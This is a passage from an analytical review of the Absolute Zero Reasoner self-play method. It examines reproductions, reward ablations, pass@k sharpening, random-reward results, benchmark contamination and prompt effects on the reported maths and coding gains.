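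This reward raised the coding average by 1.5 points and the mathematics average by 2.7 compared with AZR's own reward. The mathematics result is uncertain because scores with the new reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. Calculating it also slows each step. After 69 GPU-hours with each method, the new reward led by only 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

Still, the coding result suggests that a model can learn more from one problem than from another of equal difficulty, and AZR's reward can't measure this difference. The improvement depends on a small amount of curated data, so this version no longer meets AZR's "zero data" standard.

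### The problems get harder, but do they teach more?

Chae and colleagues tested whether the problems get harder during training by giving the same models problems from different stages. A solver's success rate during training doesn't show this, because the solver is changing too. The test used 800 deduction problems, balanced across the stages, and both the trained 7B Coder model and its starting model attempted each one eight times.

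Problems from later in training had lower success rates and got longer answers, so the proposer had started writing harder ones. The trained model also varied the length of its answers with difficulty more than the starting model did. Chae and colleagues suggest that this helps it avoid thinking too little about hard problems and too much about easy ones. They tested only deduction problems, so abduction and induction problems may have developed differently.

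A hard problem can teach a model little if it is just a long calculation with no reusable pattern. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a model could learn from AZR-style problems. They trained a model on the problems and added up how much its prediction of each piece of text improved between first seeing it and finishing training. The total is low if the problems are trivial, because there is nothing to learn, or if they look random, because learning from one doesn't help the model predict others.

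Induction problems contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction problems. This fits the original ablations, where adding induction improved results much more than adding abduction did.

Over several rounds of self-play, however, Liu and colleagues found that the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The solver also got worse, and the proposer fell back on a narrow range of problems. In the original AZR results, by contrast, the 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 steps. Liu and colleagues' experiments were small, and they warn that the measure isn't yet widely validated and can't replace accuracy. But their results are a good reason not to treat rising difficulty as proof of a better curriculum.

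### Is the proposer the critical component?

Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is "the critical component for improvement" because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult problems. Their experiments don't test this directly. They trained a 3B Coder model with a frozen proposer but report only its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices of tokens are. Entropy stayed higher than in normal AZR training, but this doesn't show whether the model did better or worse on benchmarks. From the experiment with the 50% reward, they infer that other components play a larger role than reward design.

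Their conclusion is more plausible if "the proposer" means the supply of new problems rather than the training that rewards the model for setting them. AZR could depend heavily on new problems even if an untrained proposer can write nearly all the useful ones. The ablation without past examples offers some support, since making the prompt less varied lowered the score by 3.0 points, about twice as much as removing proposer training. But the 1.6-point difference between those two versions is within the sampling error. All four ablations let the model keep writing new problems, so they can't show how much the supply matters.

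### The experiment that would isolate the value of self-set problems

The right comparison would train the same starting model on the same three problem types with the same amount of computing, but take the programs from a human-written collection. If this version matched AZR, the benefit would come from practising with programs, regardless of who wrote them. Having the model set its own problems would then save the work of collecting programs but not produce a better model. If AZR scored higher, its own problems would be adding something the collection lacked.

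A third version could train on a fixed set of programs that the model wrote before training began. This would help show whether any advantage came from the model writing its own problems or from getting new ones throughout training.

In their closest test to the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues filled AZR's initial stock with programs from a LeetCode dataset instead of the model's own. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as in normal AZR training. Mathematics scores were lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because a model learns mathematical reasoning better from problems it wrote itself. They give no figures for either result.

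The LeetCode programs replaced only the initial stock, and the model kept adding its own programs during training. The usual initial stock holds 256 programs, and the model can add up to 64 of each type per step. If the LeetCode stock was the same size, new programs could have outnumbered the originals after about four steps. The experiment therefore shows more about the effect of AZR's starting programs than about the effect of the problems it practises on for the rest of training.

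Studies of other self-play methods have compared self-set tasks with curated ones more closely. *SCOPE* (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended tasks, either with tasks and marking criteria that the model wrote itself or with about 9,000 curated prompts. The same model judged the answers in both cases. Training on self-set tasks raised scores on short factual questions by 7.8 to 13.8 points, more than training on the curated prompts did. However, stronger AI models had written the marking criteria for the curated prompts, so the two setups differed in who wrote the criteria as well as who set the tasks.

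In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains AI agents on tasks that take many steps, human-written tasks worked better. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, a 30B model completed 59.7% of the test tasks after practising on its own and 62.7% after practising on human-annotated ones. The two studies' results conflict, and neither study used AZR's programming problems, so they don't show which source of problems would be better for AZR.

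## What have other teams found when they tested AZR?

One team tested the AZR-Coder model that Zhao and colleagues released and reproduced the published scores on two coding benchmarks. Another team retrained AZR from the same starting model and got little more than a third of the published maths gain. The main retraining study found overall gains of 3.5 to 8.9 points on newer starting models.

Most of these teams were introducing a new self-play method and used AZR as a baseline. This is still common. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (October 2026), for example, includes AZR among its seven baselines. But several papers reuse AZR scores from an earlier paper, so there are fewer independent tests of AZR than papers reporting its scores.

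### Testing the released model

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) tested AZR-Coder alongside a model trained on 601 human-written LiveCodeBench questions from before August 2024. Both models started from the 7B Coder version of Qwen2.5. The main test was 216 later LiveCodeBench questions. The table gives scores with greedy decoding, and its last row is an average of three training runs.

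| Model | LiveCodeBench (216 questions) | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Coder before training | 13.9 | 79.9 | 69.6 |
| AZR-Coder | 17.1 | 83.5 | 69.6 |
| Trained on 601 human-written problems | 18.2 | 78.7 | 69.3 |

AZR-Coder's HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores are the same as in the AZR paper. The starting model's HumanEval+ score is also within one task of the 80.5% that Zhao and colleagues reported, although other teams had measured 53%.

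The human-data model was trained on the same type of problem as LiveCodeBench uses, yet it solved only about two more of the 216 questions than AZR-Coder. AZR-Coder solved about eight more HumanEval+ tasks than the human-data model. Neither difference is statistically significant. When the models sampled their answers at random, the human-data model led on LiveCodeBench by 1.4 points, or by 2.9 if the team chose the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its LiveCodeBench score. For coding, the problems AZR set itself worked about as well as a small set of contest problems. The experiment did not cover mathematics.

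Both models' scores are probably a little too high, because both teams chose checkpoints using benchmark results. According to Jana and colleagues, the AZR team trained its 7B Coder model for 350 steps and then picked the checkpoint with the best overall performance on its coding and mathematics benchmarks. Scores go up and down during training, so the best checkpoint's score is usually partly due to luck.

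### Training AZR again

*CompassPlay* retrained AZR-Coder most thoroughly, in three runs of 200 steps each. It averaged 11 tests from the last 50 steps of each run instead of picking the best one. Four of its mathematics benchmarks also appear in the AZR paper. The table compares the scores before and after training. The retrained model's Minerva score is calculated from its reported average.

| Benchmark | AZR paper | Retrained in *CompassPlay* |
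|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| Minerva | 17.3 → 36.4 | 18.0 → 26.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |
| Average | 33.3 → 51.2 | 33.9 → 40.4 |

The retrained models gained 6.5 points on average, compared with 17.9 in the AZR paper. The two teams' models started with almost identical averages, so different test set-ups are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Chance differences between runs can't explain it either. On MATH500, the retrained models scored 11.9 points lower than the published one, while the standard deviation across the three runs was only 2.6.

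Shorter training and choosing the best checkpoint probably each account for some of the difference, but it is unclear how much. The retraining still confirms that practice on programming tasks the model sets itself improves maths scores, but a typical run may produce less than the published 15.2-point gain in the maths average.

The coding gains are harder to compare. The starting model scored 40.0% on LiveCodeBench in *CompassPlay* but 19.9% in the AZR paper, so the teams must have used different questions or tasks from that benchmark.

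Wingard described a much smaller reproduction on the forum LessWrong. A team of three built it in about five days as their final project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They used a 3B model and replaced general Python programs with a single type of number-theory problem, finding inverses modulo a prime. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Over 200 epochs, accuracy on unseen problems of this type rose by about 10 points.

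The team didn't run any coding or mathematics benchmarks, so it didn't test AZR's benchmark claims. The result also provides little evidence about self-set problems, because the solver practised on problems prepared in advance whenever the proposer's replies were badly formatted, which they were until about step 180. When the proposer learned the format, the solver's accuracy fell. Wingard suspects that learning to format problems made the model worse at formatting answers, and that longer training might have fixed this.

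### Qwen3 and OctoThinker

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used AZR's public code to train four newer starting models. Two were Base models from Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5, and two were Llama-based OctoThinker models. They tested the trained models on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks, which include graduate-level science questions. None of the benchmarks tested coding, AZR's strongest subject.

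The team compared AZR with three other methods. In Huang and colleagues' R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. The most common answer counts as correct. In SPICE, the new method, a model writes questions about documents from a collection of 20,000, then answers them without seeing the documents. In the third method, a much larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, writes the questions. The table gives averages over all 11 benchmarks.

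| Starting model | Untrained | AZR | AZR's gain | R-Zero | Questions from 32B model | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 40.7 | 4.9 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.5 | 3.5 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.7 | 7.0 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.4 | 8.9 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Models trained with AZR scored slightly higher than models trained on the 32B model's questions in three of the four cases. That is a good result for self-generated problems, since the 32B model should have far more knowledge than the models trained on its questions.

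SPICE came first every time, but researchers introducing a new method have a reason to show it beating older ones. They usually know their own method's settings best and have little incentive to spend as long tuning a rival's. The SPICE team did use the same training infrastructure and tests for every method, which makes the comparison fairer than one between scores from different papers.

Some individual scores in this study call for caution. SPICE's score matches that of the untrained model or another method to one decimal place in 20 of the 44 combinations of starting model and benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, for example, AZR and SPICE both score 18.4% on AIME 2024 and 18.2% on AIME 2025. Two such matches would be quite a coincidence, because each AIME score averages 32 attempts at every question. A tie is unsurprising on a 40-question set such as AMC.

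### Do the size and family patterns recur?

In the original paper, larger Coder models gained more and the Llama model gained least. The newer results don't clearly repeat either pattern. The larger OctoThinker model gained 1.9 points more than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen3 model gained 1.4 points less. Each of these differences has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so neither is significant.

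Much of the variation comes from GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. The next table separates AZR's gain on GSM8K from the average gains on the other benchmarks.

| Starting model | GSM8K | Other six mathematics benchmarks | Four general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 31.5 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 18.4 | 6.5 | 10.2 |

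Qwen3-8B already scored 91.2% on GSM8K before training, so it had little room to improve. On the other six mathematics benchmarks, the larger model in each family gained more than the smaller one, though the difference was only 0.4 points for Qwen3.

Both OctoThinker models gained more overall than either Qwen3 model, reversing the pattern between the Llama and Qwen families in the original experiments. So Llama's small gain in those experiments doesn't mean that AZR works only on Qwen models. Extra mathematics training may have given the OctoThinker models the ability that plain Llama lacked.

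But some of OctoThinker's improvement probably came from learning to present its answers in a form the grader could read. GPQA-Diamond, one of the general reasoning tests, has four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Before AZR training, OctoThinker-3B scored 3.5%, presumably because the grader could rarely find a valid choice in its replies. AZR raised its score to 19.2%, still below the guessing rate, and raised OctoThinker-8B's score from 15.7% to 27.8%, slightly above that rate.

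### How close does AZR come to training on curated data?

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compared AZR with General-Reasoner, a model trained on all 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a dataset collected from the web. Their own method, R-Few, is a version of R-Zero that also uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, both as examples for the question writer and as practice for the solver.

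The team reran R-Zero but copied the AZR and SPICE scores from the SPICE paper. It left out the two AIME exams, so the averages below, over nine benchmarks, are higher.

| Model | Curated questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| AZR | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 0 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few (1%) | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few (5%) | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
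| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

AZR gained 5.0 points on the 4B model and 2.9 on the 8B, or 40% and 48% of General-Reasoner's gains. It trailed General-Reasoner on Minerva by 15.8 points at 4B and 9.7 at 8B, but led by 1.5 points on OlympiadBench at 8B. AZR compared better in the original paper, where it roughly matched several models trained on curated data. General-Reasoner trained on far more questions than most of those models, and the nine benchmarks again include no coding.

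Adding a little curated data to self-play helped a lot. With 5% of WebInstruct, R-Few scored 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner on the 8B model but was still 3.6 points behind on the 4B model.

AZR and R-Zero are too close to rank. On the 4B model, the R-Zero scores in the SPICE paper average 46.6 over these nine benchmarks, slightly below AZR's 46.9. When Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero, it averaged 48.2, above AZR. More than half of the 1.6-point increase comes from GPQA-Diamond, where R-Zero scored 27.8% in the SPICE paper and 36.4% in the rerun.

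Yu and colleagues write that models trained with AZR and R-Zero often stop improving quickly, but they didn't train AZR themselves. There is good evidence of this problem for R-Zero. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used R-Zero to train Qwen3-4B for five rounds. The model's average maths score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. The questions R-Zero generated also became repetitive, and by the end an AI judge classed 84% of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones.

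AZR avoids one likely cause of this decline. R-Zero trains on its own most common answer to each problem, so when that answer is wrong, the model learns the mistake. Liu, Jin and colleagues note that the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% during R-Zero's training. AZR gets its answers by running the programs, so they stay correct, although its problems could still become repetitive.

### The same AZR scores with different baselines

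*R-Diverse* also lists AZR scores on the two Qwen3 models. At each size, six of the ten scores are identical to those in the SPICE paper, so they don't look like they come from a new training run. But the untrained models' scores often differ widely between the two papers, which greatly changes how much AZR appears to help.

In *SAGE*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a third set of scores for Qwen3-4B. They say they trained AZR for 200 steps on each of their three starting models, but four of AZR's mathematics scores on Qwen3-4B also match those in the SPICE paper exactly. The table shows two of those scores, plus one from a general knowledge and reasoning test that *SAGE* doesn't include.

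| Benchmark | AZR's score on Qwen3-4B | Untrained, Liu, Jin and colleagues | Untrained, Li and colleagues | Untrained, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.3 | 72.6 | 87.8 | 94.5 |
| MATH | 76.2 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 87.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.6 | 51.6 | 37.4 | – |

Depending on the baseline, AZR raised the GSM8K score by 16.7 or 1.5 points, or lowered it by 5.2, and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 1.0 or 15.2 points.

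*SAGE* reports an overall average of 55.7 for untrained Qwen3-4B and 49.5 for Qwen3-4B trained with AZR. The drop is poor evidence that AZR did any harm, because the two numbers don't come from the same tests. The AZR scores match those of another team, which measured a much weaker untrained model.

*SAGE*'s results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have a similar problem. Its AZR scores for that model on HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published for AZR-Base, which started from a different model. Five matches are very unlikely to be chance.

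The scores for the third model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, have no such matches. AZR raised its coding average by 1.5 points and lowered its maths average by 1.5, leaving it 0.5 points worse over all nine benchmarks. If this was a fresh run, AZR did almost nothing for a small model that Alibaba had already tuned. Code training similarly did little for the maths scores of the 7B Instruct models in the original comparison.

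Percentages can also make a lead look larger than it is. *Agent0* (2025), which trains models to use tools, reports outperforming AZR by 10.6% on Qwen3-8B. This is probably a relative figure, so the lead would be about 5.5 points rather than 10.6. *R-Diverse* gives maths averages for AZR, R-Zero and a third method that *Agent0* also reports beating. Raising each average by the percentage lead *Agent0* reports over that method gives *Agent0* a score of about 58.2 each time, compared with AZR's 52.7.

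### Does the best reward depend on the method?

Liu, Jin and colleagues also tried AZR's proposer reward inside SPICE. On Qwen3-4B, the overall average was 40.7 with AZR's reward and 44.9 with SPICE's own reward, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Chae and colleagues had found the opposite in AZR itself. The separate maths and general averages listed for AZR's reward in SPICE imply an overall average of 41.9, not 40.7, so one of these figures must be wrong.

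The training algorithms may explain the conflict, since SPICE compares several answers to the same question and AZR doesn't.

### Other self-play methods against human-written tasks

*Explorer-Zero* compares self-play with human-written tasks more directly than most of these studies do, though it doesn't test AZR. Its agents explore a simulated environment, set themselves tasks and check whether they reach the required state. Besides the 30B agent on AppWorld, the paper tested 4B agents on household tasks in ALFWorld and science tasks in ScienceWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

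| Test | Untrained | Self-play | Human-written tasks | Self-play, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (30B) | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 |
| ALFWorld (4B) | 17.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| ScienceWorld (4B) | 7.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

In *Explorer-Zero*, self-play produced gains 84% to 92% as large as those from human-written tasks, roughly twice the share that AZR achieved against General-Reasoner. The two comparisons aren't equivalent because *Explorer-Zero*'s agents practised in the same environments they were tested in, while AZR practised on programs but was tested on mathematics and general reasoning.

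The agents did best when they trained on self-set tasks first and human-written ones afterwards. Part of that advantage may come from the 200 extra steps of self-play. Jana and colleagues also got their best LiveCodeBench results by combining the two sources. Their version of AZR, which used hard human-written problems to guide the proposer, scored 19.8% on the 216 questions. The score was 20.5% with added training on the human-written problems and 18.2% with training on those problems alone, although results varied by several points between runs.

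## Does the training add ability or draw out what the model already had?

On current evidence, AZR mostly draws out abilities the model already had. It seems to make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, and part of the maths gain probably comes from presenting answers better. Qwen2.5 models had also memorised some of the test questions, but AZR's gains are nearly as large on benchmarks that show little sign of this. Nobody has yet run the control experiments needed to measure how much each factor contributes.

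### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It can distinguish a model that solves a problem one time in ten from one that never solves it, which a benchmark can't do with one answer per question.

Suppose a test has two questions. Before training, a model solves one in 40% of attempts and the other in 5%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts but never solves the harder one.

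| Attempts per question (k) | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

Training doubled the model's score with one attempt per problem, but the trained model can solve fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on answers it already favoured. If training had added ability, the trained model should stay ahead even with many attempts.

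A large k also gives a model more chances to be right by luck. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B saw only the first 40% of an AIME 2025 problem and still reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### AZR wins at small k but not at large k

Chae and colleagues compared AZR's 3B and 7B Coder models with their starting models on benchmarks including HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. The AZR models did better at small k and the starting models did better at large k, as expected if training sharpens abilities the model already had. However, the starting models' lead at large k was not statistically significant.

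Chae and colleagues infer that AZR preserves the starting model's range better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because its practice problems keep changing. The comparison is indirect, since their pass@k charts include no RLVR model. They rely instead on earlier work by Yang Yue and others, some of whom also developed AZR. That work found that starting models consistently overtook RLVR-trained models at large k. A non-significant gap also doesn't prove that AZR preserved the full range, because a 30-question exam could easily miss a real decline. There is no sign in these results that AZR enlarged the set of problems the models can solve, and no firm evidence that the set shrank.

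Entropy fell during training at both model sizes, meaning the models' token choices became less varied, which fits sharpening. AZR training left about 46% of the 7B model's parameters unchanged, a smaller share than in RLVR models from the same starting point but a larger one than in models fine-tuned on worked solutions. This count can't show whether the changes added ability.

### Can AZR go beyond the starting model's range?

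Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that the training can't add ability. In their description, each update multiplies the probability of a response by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero no matter how many updates follow. A problem whose correct answers all start at zero would therefore remain unsolved, even with unlimited attempts.

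The argument applies to a model that learns only from its own current responses, without solutions from elsewhere or deliberate exploration outside its range. AZR learns this way. The argument holds for any choice of problems, so it still applies even though AZR sets its own.

The theorem applies only to answers that start with zero probability. Apart from rounding, a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for answers that start below some small threshold. It limits how much the total probability of those answers can grow in one update, and they conclude that this probability stays negligible.

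But growth compounds, so if the limit allowed 5% growth per update, 500 updates could multiply the probability by about 39 billion. A more practical reason to expect little growth is that a model almost never samples such an unlikely answer, so it almost never receives a reward for it.

The argument also treats the answers to each problem separately, but in a real network, practice on one problem changes the answers to others. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. One could describe this as drawing out the skill of doing single steps or as adding the ability to do long problems. Under pass@k, it would look like new ability at any k small enough to be practical.

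Wu and colleagues observed something similar when they trained the 7B Math version of Qwen2.5 on generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, rewarding accurate answers. Its score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own starting model's best-of-16 score. Sixteen attempts is a fairly weak test of what a starting model can do, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills into something the model could rarely do before.

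Even if the limit were strict, it would apply equally to the models AZR competes with, because RLVR on human-written problems uses the same kind of update. Training on worked solutions from people or a stronger model could avoid this limit.

### Random rewards also raise Qwen's scores

If training mainly draws out existing ability, even a poor reward might work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B Math version on mathematics questions for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule. Under the random rule, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, correct or not. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

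| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding answers at random raised the MATH500 score almost three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. The Base version also improved clearly when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers or format alone. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards, and some got worse.

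Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning. The Math version often answers a mathematics question by writing Python and working out the result without running the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH500 answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers used code.

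This change of style probably explains less than half of the gain. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, raising the share of code answers from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points.

Qwen's habit of working through Python by hand still matters for AZR, because the model practises the same skill in AZR's deduction and abduction problems. AZR could have improved Qwen's maths scores by making the model reason in code more often, or more accurately. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often their models' maths answers contain code, but counting this before and after training would be an easy check.

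The random-reward results don't show that AZR's own rewards are useless. Shao and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, while AZR saw no mathematics problems after pretraining. They also didn't test the Coder version.

### Had Qwen already seen the test questions?

Wu and colleagues suspected that random rewards were helping Qwen recall answers it had memorised. To test for memorisation, they gave models the first part of a benchmark problem and had them complete it. In one case, they gave the Base version only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The rest of the question is about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The model completed it word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7.

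Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the Math version reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The table lists the reconstruction rates beside AZR's gains. For AMC, Wu and colleagues used the longer, 83-question version.

| Benchmark | Reconstructed by Math (%) | Reconstructed by Base (%) | Reconstructed by Llama (%) | AZR-Base's gain (points) | AZR-Coder's gain (points) |
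|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 13.2 | 19.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

If AZR mainly helped models recall answers, its gains should be much larger on the first three benchmarks than on the last two. AZR-Base's gains don't fit that pattern, averaging 10.4 points on the first three and 11.6 on the last two. AZR-Coder's gains average 16.5 and 12.9, a modest difference in the direction expected from memorisation. Wu and colleagues didn't test the Coder version, so the number of these questions it had memorised is unknown.

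AZR also had less opportunity to strengthen its recall of memorised answers. During random-reward training, a model answers mathematics questions thousands of times, and each attempt can reinforce an answer it has memorised. AZR trained only on questions about its own programs, so any effect on its recall of memorised mathematics would have to be indirect.

AIME 2025 is the test least likely to be contaminated, because its questions are newer than the starting models. But the 7B AZR-Coder's 6.7-point gain amounts to two questions, from one correct answer to three. AZR-Base went from one to four. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards clearly did better on this exam than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AZR-Coder's gain exceeds the top of that range by less than one question.

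Contamination probably distorts the comparison with curated-data models too. Oat-Zero and PRIME-Zero, which have the two highest maths averages, both started from the Math version, where the signs of memorisation are strongest. Later tests of AZR on Qwen3 have the same problem, since Qwen3's 4B and 8B Base models reconstructed 21.8% and 32.0% of the MATH500 problems.

Wu and colleagues did not test models on any coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, AZR-Coder gained 11.8 points across all 880 questions, but only 3.2 points on the 216 later questions that Jana and colleagues used. The difference could be due to memorisation of older questions, harder later questions, or a different test set-up.

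### How a prompt can lower the starting score

A gain also depends on how well the starting model did, and a badly chosen prompt can make it look much weaker than it is. Chatbots receive their input inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. A model without instruction tuning may not know how to respond to it. Wu and colleagues measured MATH500 scores with and without the template, using greedy decoding:

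| Qwen2.5 version (7B) | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Math | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |

The template lowered Base's score by 27.6 points and Math's by 21.6, but made almost no difference to Instruct's. If Base is measured with the template, just training it to handle the markers could therefore produce a reported gain of more than 20 points.

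Training with random rewards raised the Math version's score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% it scored without a template before any training. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, higher than both untrained scores. A post from the same project, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt unrelated to the task that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

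AZR-Base's MATH500 gain doesn't seem to depend much on this effect. Zhao and colleagues measured its starting model at 64.8%, close to 67.6%, the higher of the two scores that Wu and colleagues found. If the baseline were 67.6%, the gain would be 6.8 points instead of 9.6.

The Coder version is harder to judge. It started at only 54.0% on MATH500, and the 14B Coder model's very low starting score in maths also suggests trouble with presentation. AceCoder-Rule, which started from the same version, provides a rough check:

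| Benchmark | Gain with AceCoder-Rule (points) | Gain with AZR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| Minerva | 10.3 | 19.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.5 | 16.3 |

Between a third and just over half of AZR's gain on these benchmarks also appeared after quite different training on code. That part may come from better-presented answers, or from something else that any reinforcement learning on code would bring out. The rest could reflect the problems AZR generated for itself or its longer training.

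### Why would random rewards work at all?

Researchers still disagree about this. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in June 2025, but their February 2026 revision attributed the gains to clipping. Many RLVR algorithms clip updates, which means they limit how far one update can move a token's probability. A typical limit is 20% of the current probability, so a token at 50% can rise only to 60%. For a token at 85%, the cap would be 102%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never restricts its rise. On average, even random updates would then favour what the model already tends to do. AZR's algorithm belongs to a family that uses clipping, so the same bias could affect it.

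Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to teach a model anything useful. They found that clipping makes a model more confident, but that greater confidence alone doesn't raise scores. In their account, random rewards do less damage to strong models because those models produce fewer wrong answers to reward by mistake. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, whereas earlier work found the effect mostly limited to Qwen.

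Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is contamination. On their newly generated arithmetic problems, performance improved steadily with correct rewards, did not reliably improve with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. But besides being new, these problems differ from MATH500 because they are long calculations with decimal answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the Math version after training with spurious rewards and found a group of middle layers that appears to trigger the recall of memorised answers. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, and on the same questions whether the rewards had been correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute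 that gain to better formatting and existing ability, not memory.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using OLMo models saved at different points in pretraining. They suggest that some models have dormant ability, which further training can make usable without information about which answers are correct. In one experiment, they trained an earlier and a later version of the same model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because both versions were rewarded for the same wrong answers.

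*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in rewards, calls the question open. Memorisation is a well-supported explanation for the Math version's gains on MATH500, but it doesn't explain gains on new problems. Dormant ability and better formatting remain plausible explanations for both old and new problems, and the role of clipping is still disputed. Dormant ability is the most relevant explanation for AZR, because it doesn't require the model to practise on questions from the subject being tested.

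### Tests that would settle the question for AZR

The most informative experiment would keep AZR's problems but reward the solver at random. All four ablations by Zhao and colleagues still reward correct answers. If the 7B Coder model kept most of its 15.2-point maths gain with random rewards, checking its answers in Python would contribute little to that gain. If the gain disappeared, correct rewards would be essential, although they could still be working mainly by making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

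A second run could reward any answer in the required format. This would measure how much of the gain comes from formatting, a particular concern for AZR because its reward includes a format penalty. Leaving the proposer untrained in both runs, as one existing ablation did, would be the simplest way to change only the solver's reward.

Researchers should also give the starting model the prompt that suits it best, check the Coder version for memorised questions, and compare pass@k on problems newer than the model. Mathematics contests from 2026 would qualify but have few questions. Wu and colleagues' generator can supply thousands of new problems, but only in arithmetic.

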